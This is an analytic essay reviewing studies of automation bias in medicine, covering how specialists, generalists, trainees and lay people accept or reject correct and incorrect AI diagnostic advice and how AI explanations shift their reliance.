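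People who labelled more accurately without help were no better at rejecting the wrong labels. One participant accepted 58% of them despite above-average accuracy in the first part of the experiment, while the participant who accepted the fewest, 8%, had been below average. Yu and colleagues similarly found that radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how AI would affect them.

The larger problem was in the parts of the notes the software had left blank. Participants with pre-filled notes marked a median of 58% of the terms the software had not suggested, compared with 74% for participants who started from scratch. Those with pre-filled notes also did worse than in the first part, by an average of 12 percentage points, while the others improved by four points.

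Participants did not notice this. In the exit survey, all of them said that the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining terms, and one whose result had fallen from 63% to 37% wrote that they had double-checked for anything unmarked. If an organisation asked its specialists whether they still read the whole document, their answers would therefore be sincere but unreliable. However, the labels in this study had no consequences, and students may behave differently from senior doctors who will sign the document.

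### What doctors' edits measure

Hospitals already have records of specialists correcting automated work. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) analysed 159,630 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a Los Angeles hospital between 2011 and 2023. Conventional rule-based software had drafted a report on each ECG, and a physician had finalised it. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports.

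In some of these changes, doctors added findings that the software had missed. Among the modified reports, the number mentioning an electronic ventricular pacemaker rose from 446 to 2,036 after review. Doctors also removed findings they disagreed with. They deleted the term "anterior infarct", which means damage to the front of the heart, from 44.6% of the modified reports that had originally included it.

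The 31.3% figure is the share of reports that physicians changed, not the share that contained errors or the share of the software's errors that physicians detected. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a modification, so rewording a correct report counted as much as correcting a dangerous one. They also had no independent diagnosis to compare the reports with, so an unchanged report might be one that the software got right or one where both the software and the physician were wrong. Some edits may have introduced new errors.

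Suppose the software misreads 100 of 1,000 ECGs and physicians change 313 reports. They might have fixed all 100 errors and reworded 213 correct reports, or missed every error and reworded 313 correct reports. The modification rate is 31.3% in both cases, but the correction rate is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, by which time the hospital was using newer versions of the software. Physicians may have made fewer changes because the software had improved or because they had grown used to trusting it. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues suggest that more experienced physicians may check reports more closely, but the rate does not rise steadily with experience, and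 the physicians who edit most may just be particular about wording.

To measure error detection, the hospital would need other specialists to diagnose a sample of the ECGs without seeing the software's report. The sample would have to include ECGs whose reports nobody had changed, because those reports contain the missed errors.

### Rejecting correct advice

Specialists are sometimes wrong to trust their own judgement over an AI's. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied this in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, assessed 96 videos with and without AI.

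Endoscopists ended up with a wrong diagnosis even though the AI had given the right one in 165 (16%) of the 1,034 decisions that the paper tabulates. In 154 of these, their diagnosis was wrong both without and with the AI. In the other 11, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with. In the abstract, these 11 are given as 9% of initially correct diagnoses, but in the table they are 9% of the 122 changes of diagnosis.

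The table also lets us compare the groups on the two kinds of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues distinguish. When their own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, experts adopted the AI's in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). When their own diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, experts kept their own in 13 of 18 cases (72%) and non-experts in 37 of 52 (71%). The experts were no better at resisting bad advice and, if anything, were less likely to accept good advice. The study had only four experts, so this could easily reflect a few individuals.

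Together the endoscopists were right in 69% of these decisions without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%. They therefore overruled correct AI predictions much more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Roser and colleagues attribute the rejection of the AI's advice to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a machine even when it performs well. They note that the experts were more confident than the non-experts whether or not the AI was right. In later interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". But a doctor who kept a wrong diagnosis may instead have looked again and concluded that the AI was mistaken, and the results cannot separate this from distrust.

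The autism study by Leroy and colleagues may show the same problem. When the software was right, fully trained clinicians made the right decision only 56% of the time, compared with 69% for trainees. The scepticism that helped trained clinicians with wrong suggestions may also have led them to reject some right ones, though each figure comes from just 16 decisions.

### Advice from language models

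AI has helped more in image reading than in open-ended diagnosis, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this may be because its output is easier to check in image reading. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a physician checking a language model's written diagnosis and the argument for it has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach a diagnosis. No trial in the review tested this explanation.

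The review describes a trial in which 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, scored a median of 76%, while those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians with access to it missed most of its potential benefit. They may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure which.

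Another trial tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either a language model's ordinary suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those assigned the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately.

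The errors therefore affected these physicians despite the course. The trial had no group without it, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Realistic tasks and routine practice

None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and participants may have taken less care than they would at work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this matters a great deal. Among the studies of automation bias they compared, they counted nine that found it and four that did not.

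Five of the nine studies that found bias recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant knowledge for tasks that were not part of their jobs, and Ziadeh and Knoche put Levy's study in this group. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks from their own work.

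Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison of experts with crowd workers is the best argument that laboratory results exaggerate the problem among specialists, but it rests on seven studies of experts doing realistic work, and their list of nine includes one study twice. The experts knew more than the crowd workers, but they also cared more about the task and were not rushing to the next paid job. Ziadeh and Knoche emphasise motivation, so the difference may be due more to effort than to knowledge. Dratsch's experiment, which they did not count, still found a large effect when radiologists graded mammograms, a normal part of their work.

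Evidence from routine practice is more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76.

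The trial found no increase in false alarms or in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Either would be expected if the AI had often misled radiologists. But like the trial of a chatbot in ordinary practice, this one did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

Regular use of AI may also make specialists worse at working without it. The review describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the decline. If the decline is real, relying on AI weakens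 the skill that endoscopists need to notice what it has missed.

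## Doctors checking AI outside their specialty

Doctors who don't specialize in a task often have the most to gain from an AI tool that does it. An emergency doctor on a night shift may have no radiologist to ask, so software that marks a collapsed lung helps that doctor more than it helps a radiologist. But the emergency doctor also knows less that would help catch the software's mistakes. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to give specialists and other doctors the same task and the same wrong advice, which few have done. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found only three suggesting that vulnerability to AI errors differs by role and experience.

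### Radiologists and other doctors on the same X-rays

Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions, chosen at random for each doctor, were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

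Wrong advice seemed to reduce both groups' accuracy about equally. Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors were 37.5 points less accurate. But 41.7% of the other doctors erred on both cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 27.5% of radiologists. Only 17.3% of the other doctors rejected the wrong advice both times, compared with 28.3% of radiologists.

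Both patterns can hold because the first compares each group's accuracy with right and wrong advice, while the second compares the two groups with each other. Since every doctor saw two wrong suggestions, the second set of figures implies that radiologists rejected about 50% of wrong advice and the other doctors about 38%. Adding back the 40.1 and 37.5 points gives their accuracy with right advice, about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the others. Radiologists were therefore ahead by about 15 points when the advice was right and 13 points when it was wrong, which is why accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

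The other doctors rejected about 25% of correct advice, compared with 10% among radiologists, so they were not especially deferential. But they were worse at telling wrong advice from correct advice. They rejected wrong advice only about one and a half times as often as correct advice, compared with about five times as often for radiologists. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.4 for the other doctors and 1.3 for radiologists.

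The advice was right in 75% of cases. Radiologists' final answers were right in about 80% of cases and the other doctors' in about 66%, so the other doctors would have done better by accepting all the advice.

The doctors' ratings of the advice suggest that the problem began with a failure to notice the error. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often, so their general distrust of AI did not help them reject its errors.

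Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate, but they found no such link among the other doctors. That would be expected if years in internal or emergency medicine teach a doctor little about reading X-rays. However, the radiologists had more experience on average, 7.2 years against 3.8 in internal medicine and 6.0 in emergency medicine, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect seniority.

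The scoring may have overstated how well the least knowledgeable doctors did. Doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis had to suggest another, but the researchers counted the rejection as correct whatever they suggested. A doctor who replaced a false nodule with a false pneumonia therefore scored as well as one who found the broken rib. The 50% and 38% figures measure how often doctors rejected a wrong diagnosis. Doctors probably gave the right diagnosis less often than that, and the gap may have been larger outside radiology.

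The experiment also had no readings without advice, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made alone. And because people wrote the advice, a panel of radiologists considered its errors plausible. A real AI may make stranger mistakes, which a radiologist might spot at once and an emergency doctor might miss, or subtler ones that fool both. The label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, so the results describe how doctors respond to a convincing wrong diagnosis from any source.

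### Junior doctors reading ECGs

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison with ECGs. At a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology, each read 100 ECGs three times. They had no help in one round, a single suggested diagnosis in another, and four suggestions in the last. Half the single suggestions were wrong, but each set of four included the correct diagnosis. Offering several suggestions may be a useful safeguard.

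The cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of the wrong single suggestions and the others with 42.3%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but this is weak evidence that the groups were equal. The experiment's 9,000 readings came from only 30 people, 15 in each group, so even a sizeable difference could easily fail to reach significance.

Cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of correct suggestions, and non-cardiology trainees accepted 87.5%. Unlike the non-radiologists in Gaube's experiment, the non-cardiology trainees rejected only slightly more good advice than the specialists did.

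None of these doctors was a fully trained cardiologist. On average, they were in their third year of postgraduate training, and the cardiology trainees had only eight months more experience than the others. All of them worked regularly in the emergency department, where they often read ECGs. The comparison is therefore between doctors with somewhat different amounts of training in reading ECGs, and a senior cardiologist might outperform a senior oncologist by much more. However, the cardiology trainees were more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously wrong, which could make their mistakes harder for a colleague to challenge.

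A later analysis of the same readings reported that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 43.2% among the cardiology trainees and 59.0% among the others. These figures are far too large to be the harm a wrong suggestion does to a doctor who would otherwise have worked alone. Novotny and colleagues estimated that the odds of a right reading were 1.40 times as high without a suggestion as with a wrong one. At that ratio, accuracy could fall by at most about 8 percentage points, or at most 29% in relative terms, whatever level the doctors started from. The estimate pools both groups, but pooling cannot explain so large a gap.

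The figures make sense if they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, as Gaube's 40.1 and 37.5 points do. The odds of a correct reading were almost 11 times as high with a correct suggestion as with a wrong one. Assuming the trainees' accuracy with correct suggestions was about the same as their rate of agreement with them, just under 90%, relative drops would put accuracy with wrong suggestions at about 51% for the cardiology trainees and 36% for the others. Drops in percentage points would put it at about 46% and 29%. The relative interpretation fits the reported odds slightly better. Either way, the non-cardiology trainees' accuracy fell by about 13 to 16 points more.

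The trainees therefore gained more from right suggestions than they lost from wrong ones, which left them only somewhat worse off than no suggestion. Gaube's experiment may have followed the same pattern, but we cannot tell because it had no unaided readings.

### Wound-care training and medical degrees

Medical qualifications and training in a particular task usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) could compare them in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* because their 210 participants included doctors and nurses, and 90 of the 210 had a certificate in wound care. Participants judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge. They assessed six images without AI and six with an AI's recommendation. Three of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that this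 could happen.

Participants with the certificate agreed with wrong recommendations 29% of the time, and those without it 46%. Adjusting for profession, skill on the unaided images and several other factors reduced the gap to 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6). The rates for doctors and nurses were 38% and 39%, although the adjusted gap between them was 9 points. Training in the task seems to have mattered more than a medical degree. But participants chose whether to take the course, and those who did may already have been more careful.

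The question had only two substantive answers, so a person who ignored the AI and guessed would agree with a wrong recommendation half the time. The 46% figure is close to half, so some participants without the certificate may have agreed because they could not recognise the softened skin, rather than because they were biased towards the AI.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a related analysis of 223 doctors and nurses, compared the effects of the reviewer's background and the quality of the AI's advice. The odds of a right decision were ten times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. A relevant qualification multiplied the odds by only 1.4, an effect that was barely statistically significant. It was unclear whether having the AI improved accuracy overall. These results suggest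 that a hospital would gain more from a more accurate tool than from a better-trained reviewer, although a simulated task in which the AI is often wrong exaggerates the importance of its errors.

### Dermatologists and primary care doctors

In one large experiment, wrong AI advice hurt specialists and generalists almost equally. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors in 39 countries. Each doctor saw a photograph of a skin disease and typed up to three possible diagnoses. An AI then suggested one, which the doctor could ignore, add to the list or move to the top. After each image, the doctor learned the right answer.

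The AI's first choice was right 47% of the time. With its help, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right in 36% of cases instead of 27%, and primary care doctors' in 22% instead of 13%, so both groups gained nine percentage points. When the suggestion was wrong, both groups lost 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases.

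Primary care doctors seem as resistant as dermatologists here largely because they had few right answers to lose (a floor effect). If each group was about as accurate on the images the AI got wrong as it was overall, a loss of 1.2 points is about 4% of the dermatologists' right answers and 9% of the primary care doctors'. Neither loss is distinguishable from zero, so the comparison does not establish a difference between the groups either.

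When all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong and so was the AI's suggestion, primary care doctors moved the suggestion to the top of their list slightly more often than dermatologists did (14% versus 10% of the time). Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change accuracy, but it could still matter to a patient if the new diagnosis leads to a harmful treatment.

Groh and colleagues also tested an artificially improved version of the AI that was right 84% of the time. Primary care doctors using this version were four percentage points more accurate than dermatologists working alone, but with the ordinary version they were five points less accurate. On average, a good enough AI can therefore more than make up for a generalist's lack of specialist training, even if the generalist catches few of its mistakes.

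The benefit was also uneven. The ordinary AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but using it widened the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between the two by five points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that the gap widened because the AI prompted doctors to consider new diagnoses, and generalists knew less about which ones they could rule out on dark skin.

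Dermatologists can be misled by wrong advice even in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that when a language model gave a wrong answer, dermatologists who had the right one kept it 64.6% of the time. The study had no group of generalists for comparison. DHInsights (2026) reports on another dermatology experiment, with primary care doctors and lay people, in which explanations of the AI's advice sometimes did more harm than good.

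### Generalists using specialist tools

More recent trials show that AI can help generalists considerably, but the trials provide little evidence about its errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, which usually calls for a subspecialist. Two cardiologists assessed each patient from the records, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system built on a Google language model. Subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had involved AI.

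The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the assessments made without AI and 13.1% of those made with it. Important omissions fell even more, from 37.4% to 17.8%. The subspecialists worked at the centre where the researchers had developed AMIE's instructions, so they might have favoured its style, but the reduction in errors is substantial.

The general cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues find this reassuring because the doctors noticed the inventions and their final assessments still contained fewer errors. But the cardiologists could report only the inventions they noticed, and the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial cannot show what share the cardiologists caught.

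The examples suggest that some errors are much easier to catch than others. AMIE once described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. Any careful doctor could have caught that error by reading the report. In another case, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests. A poor judgement about managing a rare disease is harder to catch, because no document in the patient's file contradicts it.

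Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners. The doctors read the X-rays first without an AI's marks and then with them. With the marks, the share of small lung collapses they detected rose from 54.8% to 85.0%.

That measure could only go up, because it counted a case as captured if the doctor either recognised the collapse at first or ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's mark. The researchers also used only X-rays on which the AI was correct, so the study could not show any harm from AI errors. Even so, in 38% of the cases where doctors had initially missed the collapse, they still ordered no scan after the AI correctly marked it. Generalists, like the specialists in Roser's study of the gullet, can stick with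 a wrong answer despite good advice.

Other studies also report gains for people outside radiology. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) found that AI helped readers at every level, from qualified radiologists to first-year doctors and radiographers, detect collapsed lungs. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors in internal and emergency medicine performed about as well as radiologists when they had correct advice and a mark showing where to look, but the experiment included no wrong advice. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) describes a trial that will compare general practitioners' readings in ordinary practice with those of expert radiologists, but the trial has not yet reported results.

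### The size of the gap

Three of these experiments allow a direct comparison of how often people with and without training in the task reject wrong advice.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | 50% | 10% |
| | Internal and emergency doctors | 38% | 25% |
| Novotny and colleagues | Cardiology trainees | 69% | 10% |
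| | Other trainees | 58% | 13% |
| Kücking and colleagues | With wound-care certificate | 71% | – |
| | Without certificate | 54% | – |

The gap in rejecting wrong advice is about 13 points for X-rays, 12 for ECGs and 17 for wounds (12.5 after adjustment). These estimates are less certain than their similarity suggests. Gaube's figures are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 4 to 21 points, Novotny's are compatible with no gap, and the tasks and types of training were quite different. Taken together, the three studies still best support a moderate advantage for people trained in the task. The advantage is not universal, since Groh's experiment found no clear difference in the harm from wrong advice.

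For an accurate tool, how doctors respond to right advice (the right-hand column) may matter more than how they respond to errors. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and doctors respond to it as they did in Gaube's experiment. The non-radiologists would miss about six more of the 50 errors than the radiologists, but they would also reject about 140 more right answers. That second difference could be much smaller in practice, because doctors might well reject less advice from a tool they knew to be that reliable, and Novotny's two groups hardly differed on right suggestions. But a hospital that counted only missed errors would overlook any right answers that doctors rejected.

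Doctors reviewing AI advice outside their specialty still catch some of its errors. Those without specialist training rejected between 38% and 58% of wrong advice, while specialists missed between about 30% and 50%. But review by non-specialists can fail to improve accuracy overall. In Gaube's experiment, 75% of the advice was right, but only about 66% of the non-radiologists' decisions were. In Brno, by contrast, the non-cardiology trainees worked with suggestions that were right only half the time, and on the estimates above they got roughly 60% of their readings right.

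## How AI explanations affect people with less knowledge

A doctor who cannot judge an AI's diagnosis may still be able to judge the reasons for it. This is one of the hopes behind explainable AI, a set of methods for showing people the basis for a system's output. For example, software might outline the part of an X-ray that led it to flag a possible nodule, or briefly describe the suspicious features in words. Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist, a medical publication, that regulatory guidance has suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they do.

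An explanation helps a reader catch the AI's errors only if the reader can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. Suppose the software marks two overlapping ribs as a nodule and explains that the shadow is round and dense. An emergency doctor can look at the X-ray and confirm that it is. But overlapping ribs can also produce a shadow like that, and a doctor who doesn't know this now has one more reason to believe the wrong diagnosis. A reader without the relevant training can notice when an explanation describes something that isn't in the image, but not when it draws the wrong conclusion from a real feature.

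Readers who cannot tell a sound explanation from a flawed one will find explanations of right and wrong answers about equally convincing. They will accept more of both (a shift in criterion) without getting better at telling them apart (sensitivity). If the AI is usually right, their average accuracy will still go up, so an experiment has to include wrong answers to show whether explanations help people check the AI's advice.

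### Explanations of correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023), a follow-up to the team's earlier experiment, tested explanations only alongside correct advice. Each of 222 doctors reviewed eight chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis, sometimes with a mark on the image showing where the problem was. With the marks, doctors in internal and emergency medicine were 5.7 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.042). Radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, which could be due to chance. The gains differ by only about two points, and the researchers did not test that difference, so this is weak evidence that explanations help non-specialists more than specialists.

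Because all the advice was correct, the doctors' improved accuracy doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch errors. They would have become more accurate whether they checked the advice more carefully or simply believed it more. The internal medicine and emergency doctors rated marked advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could happen in either case. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation because it also used only correct advice, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

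### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation and included wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background judged whether moles in photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In a poll cited by Digital Health Insights, one person in three already used chatbots for health advice.

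Each participant judged 12 moles with an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One gave only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others added either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, wrote the explanations. A separate system classified the mole, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, so the explanations left out doubts and contrary evidence. Explanations that included these might have had a different effect.

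| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Lay people judged 69.7% of the moles correctly without AI and 75.8% with it. Written explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, people still did best overall with written explanations. If the same effects held for a weaker AI, people would do better with the diagnosis alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about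 58%.

The difference between the 21.1-point and 14.6-point losses could be due to chance (p = 0.108 after adjustment). There is somewhat better evidence that written explanations widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice (p = 0.035). The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that written explanations made people follow the AI than that they made its errors more harmful.

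Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar images did, and about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did. This suggests that lay people could not tell good reasons from bad ones.

In one case, the AI wrongly classified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Participants had just read a tutorial that listed asymmetry as a warning sign of melanoma, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same checklist. A careful participant could check the explanation against the photograph and the tutorial and find that it matched both. To reject it, they had to know that harmless moles of this type can also be asymmetrical.

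Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. When the AI was wrong, lay people who saw written explanations were also worse at judging when their own answers were right.

### Primary care doctors naming skin diseases

In the second experiment, which used a harder task, 153 primary care doctors looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases with the same four displays and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Most of the images showed one of four diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about 79% of the time. On a wider set of test images, its average accuracy across the four diseases was 48%.

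Doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Their accuracy improved most when the AI gave only a diagnosis (25.8 points after adjustment) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points with any display. Doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

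Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the doctors, and call it a "cognitive firewall". Xu gave a similar account to MIT News (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, 2026). On this view, a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

Only 11.5% of the doctors' first diagnoses were right, so their accuracy could not have dropped much even if they had no resistance to wrong advice. This floor effect is an inference from the reported figures, not a finding of the study. Lay people lost about a fifth of their right answers when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with no explanation, and about 30% when it added a written one, assuming they were as accurate on those moles as on the others. If doctors had lost the same shares, their accuracy would have fallen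 by only 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size. About half the doctors gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and each saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. Together they had roughly 20 correct initial answers that a wrong diagnosis could have changed, or about five for each of the four displays. When the AI was wrong, the estimated effect of a written explanation compared with a diagnosis alone ranged from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

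Accuracy also doesn't change when a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for another, as some doctors in Groh's experiment did. Xu's doctors clearly adopted many of the AI's suggestions, because the share of cases in which at least one of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16% to about 60%. They may have added wrong suggestions to their lists just as readily, without any effect on their score.

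### Doctors compared with medical students

Lay people and doctors had different tasks, so Xu and colleagues did not compare the two groups directly. They gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence for the researchers' explanation. If the students began with no more right answers than the doctors, a floor effect cannot explain why wrong advice affected them more.

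The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of participants who were deferential was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the "deferential" label also covers people who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong on their own. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong without help, and so would usually be labelled deferential even after ignoring the AI. If the students were right 8% of the time unaided (an invented figure), they would get both cases wrong about 85% of the time, and the groups would differ by about six points even if nobody had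 followed the AI. The measure works much better for the mole experiment, where a lay person who ignored the AI would get both cases wrong only about 9% of the time.

It is also unclear whether medical knowledge made the difference. Xu and colleagues gave participants short reasoning puzzles, such as working out when a patch of mould that doubles daily will cover half a loaf. Among the doctors, each extra point on the puzzles was associated with a 6.8-point lower chance of being deferential (p = 0.004). Greater knowledge of skin disease was associated with an 8.2-point lower chance, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.141). Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from a general habit of questioning first impressions.

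Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department, goes further and states that resistance scaled directly with clinical experience. The results only partly support this. Participants with 10 to 20 years' experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but those with five to ten years and those with more than 20 did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group.

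The doctors were generalists using a dermatology tool, yet they seem to have been less easily influenced than students, and there is no sign that wrong advice hurt their performance much. The study still suggests that protection can extend beyond a doctor's own specialty. But primary care doctors see rashes regularly, and their training overlaps with dermatology far more than a cardiologist's overlaps with radiology, so any protection they had may not extend to doctors working further from their own field.

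### Seeing the AI's advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half answered alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again. The others saw the diagnosis before they first answered. The researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider.

Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both lay people and doctors, as in Schlicker's experiment with heart recordings. Among those who had seen the AI first, hiding its advice changed accuracy by only 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 for doctors, so most of the advice's influence seems to have lasted.

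People can be equally accurate and still differ in how closely they follow the AI. Lay people who saw the AI's output first were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to defer to it, depending on the display. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

The evidence on doctors is weaker. Those who saw a written explanation first were 19 percentage points more likely to defer to the AI. After adjustment the difference was 12 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4 points less likely to 29 points more likely. Because that range includes no difference, the study cannot establish Columbia DBMI's claim that doctors were noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI first, though it may be true.

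### Explanations that reveal a faulty model

An explanation could reveal that an AI based its diagnosis on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, and some of the AI models were systematically biased. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

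The explanations made the bias visible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to distrust the prediction.

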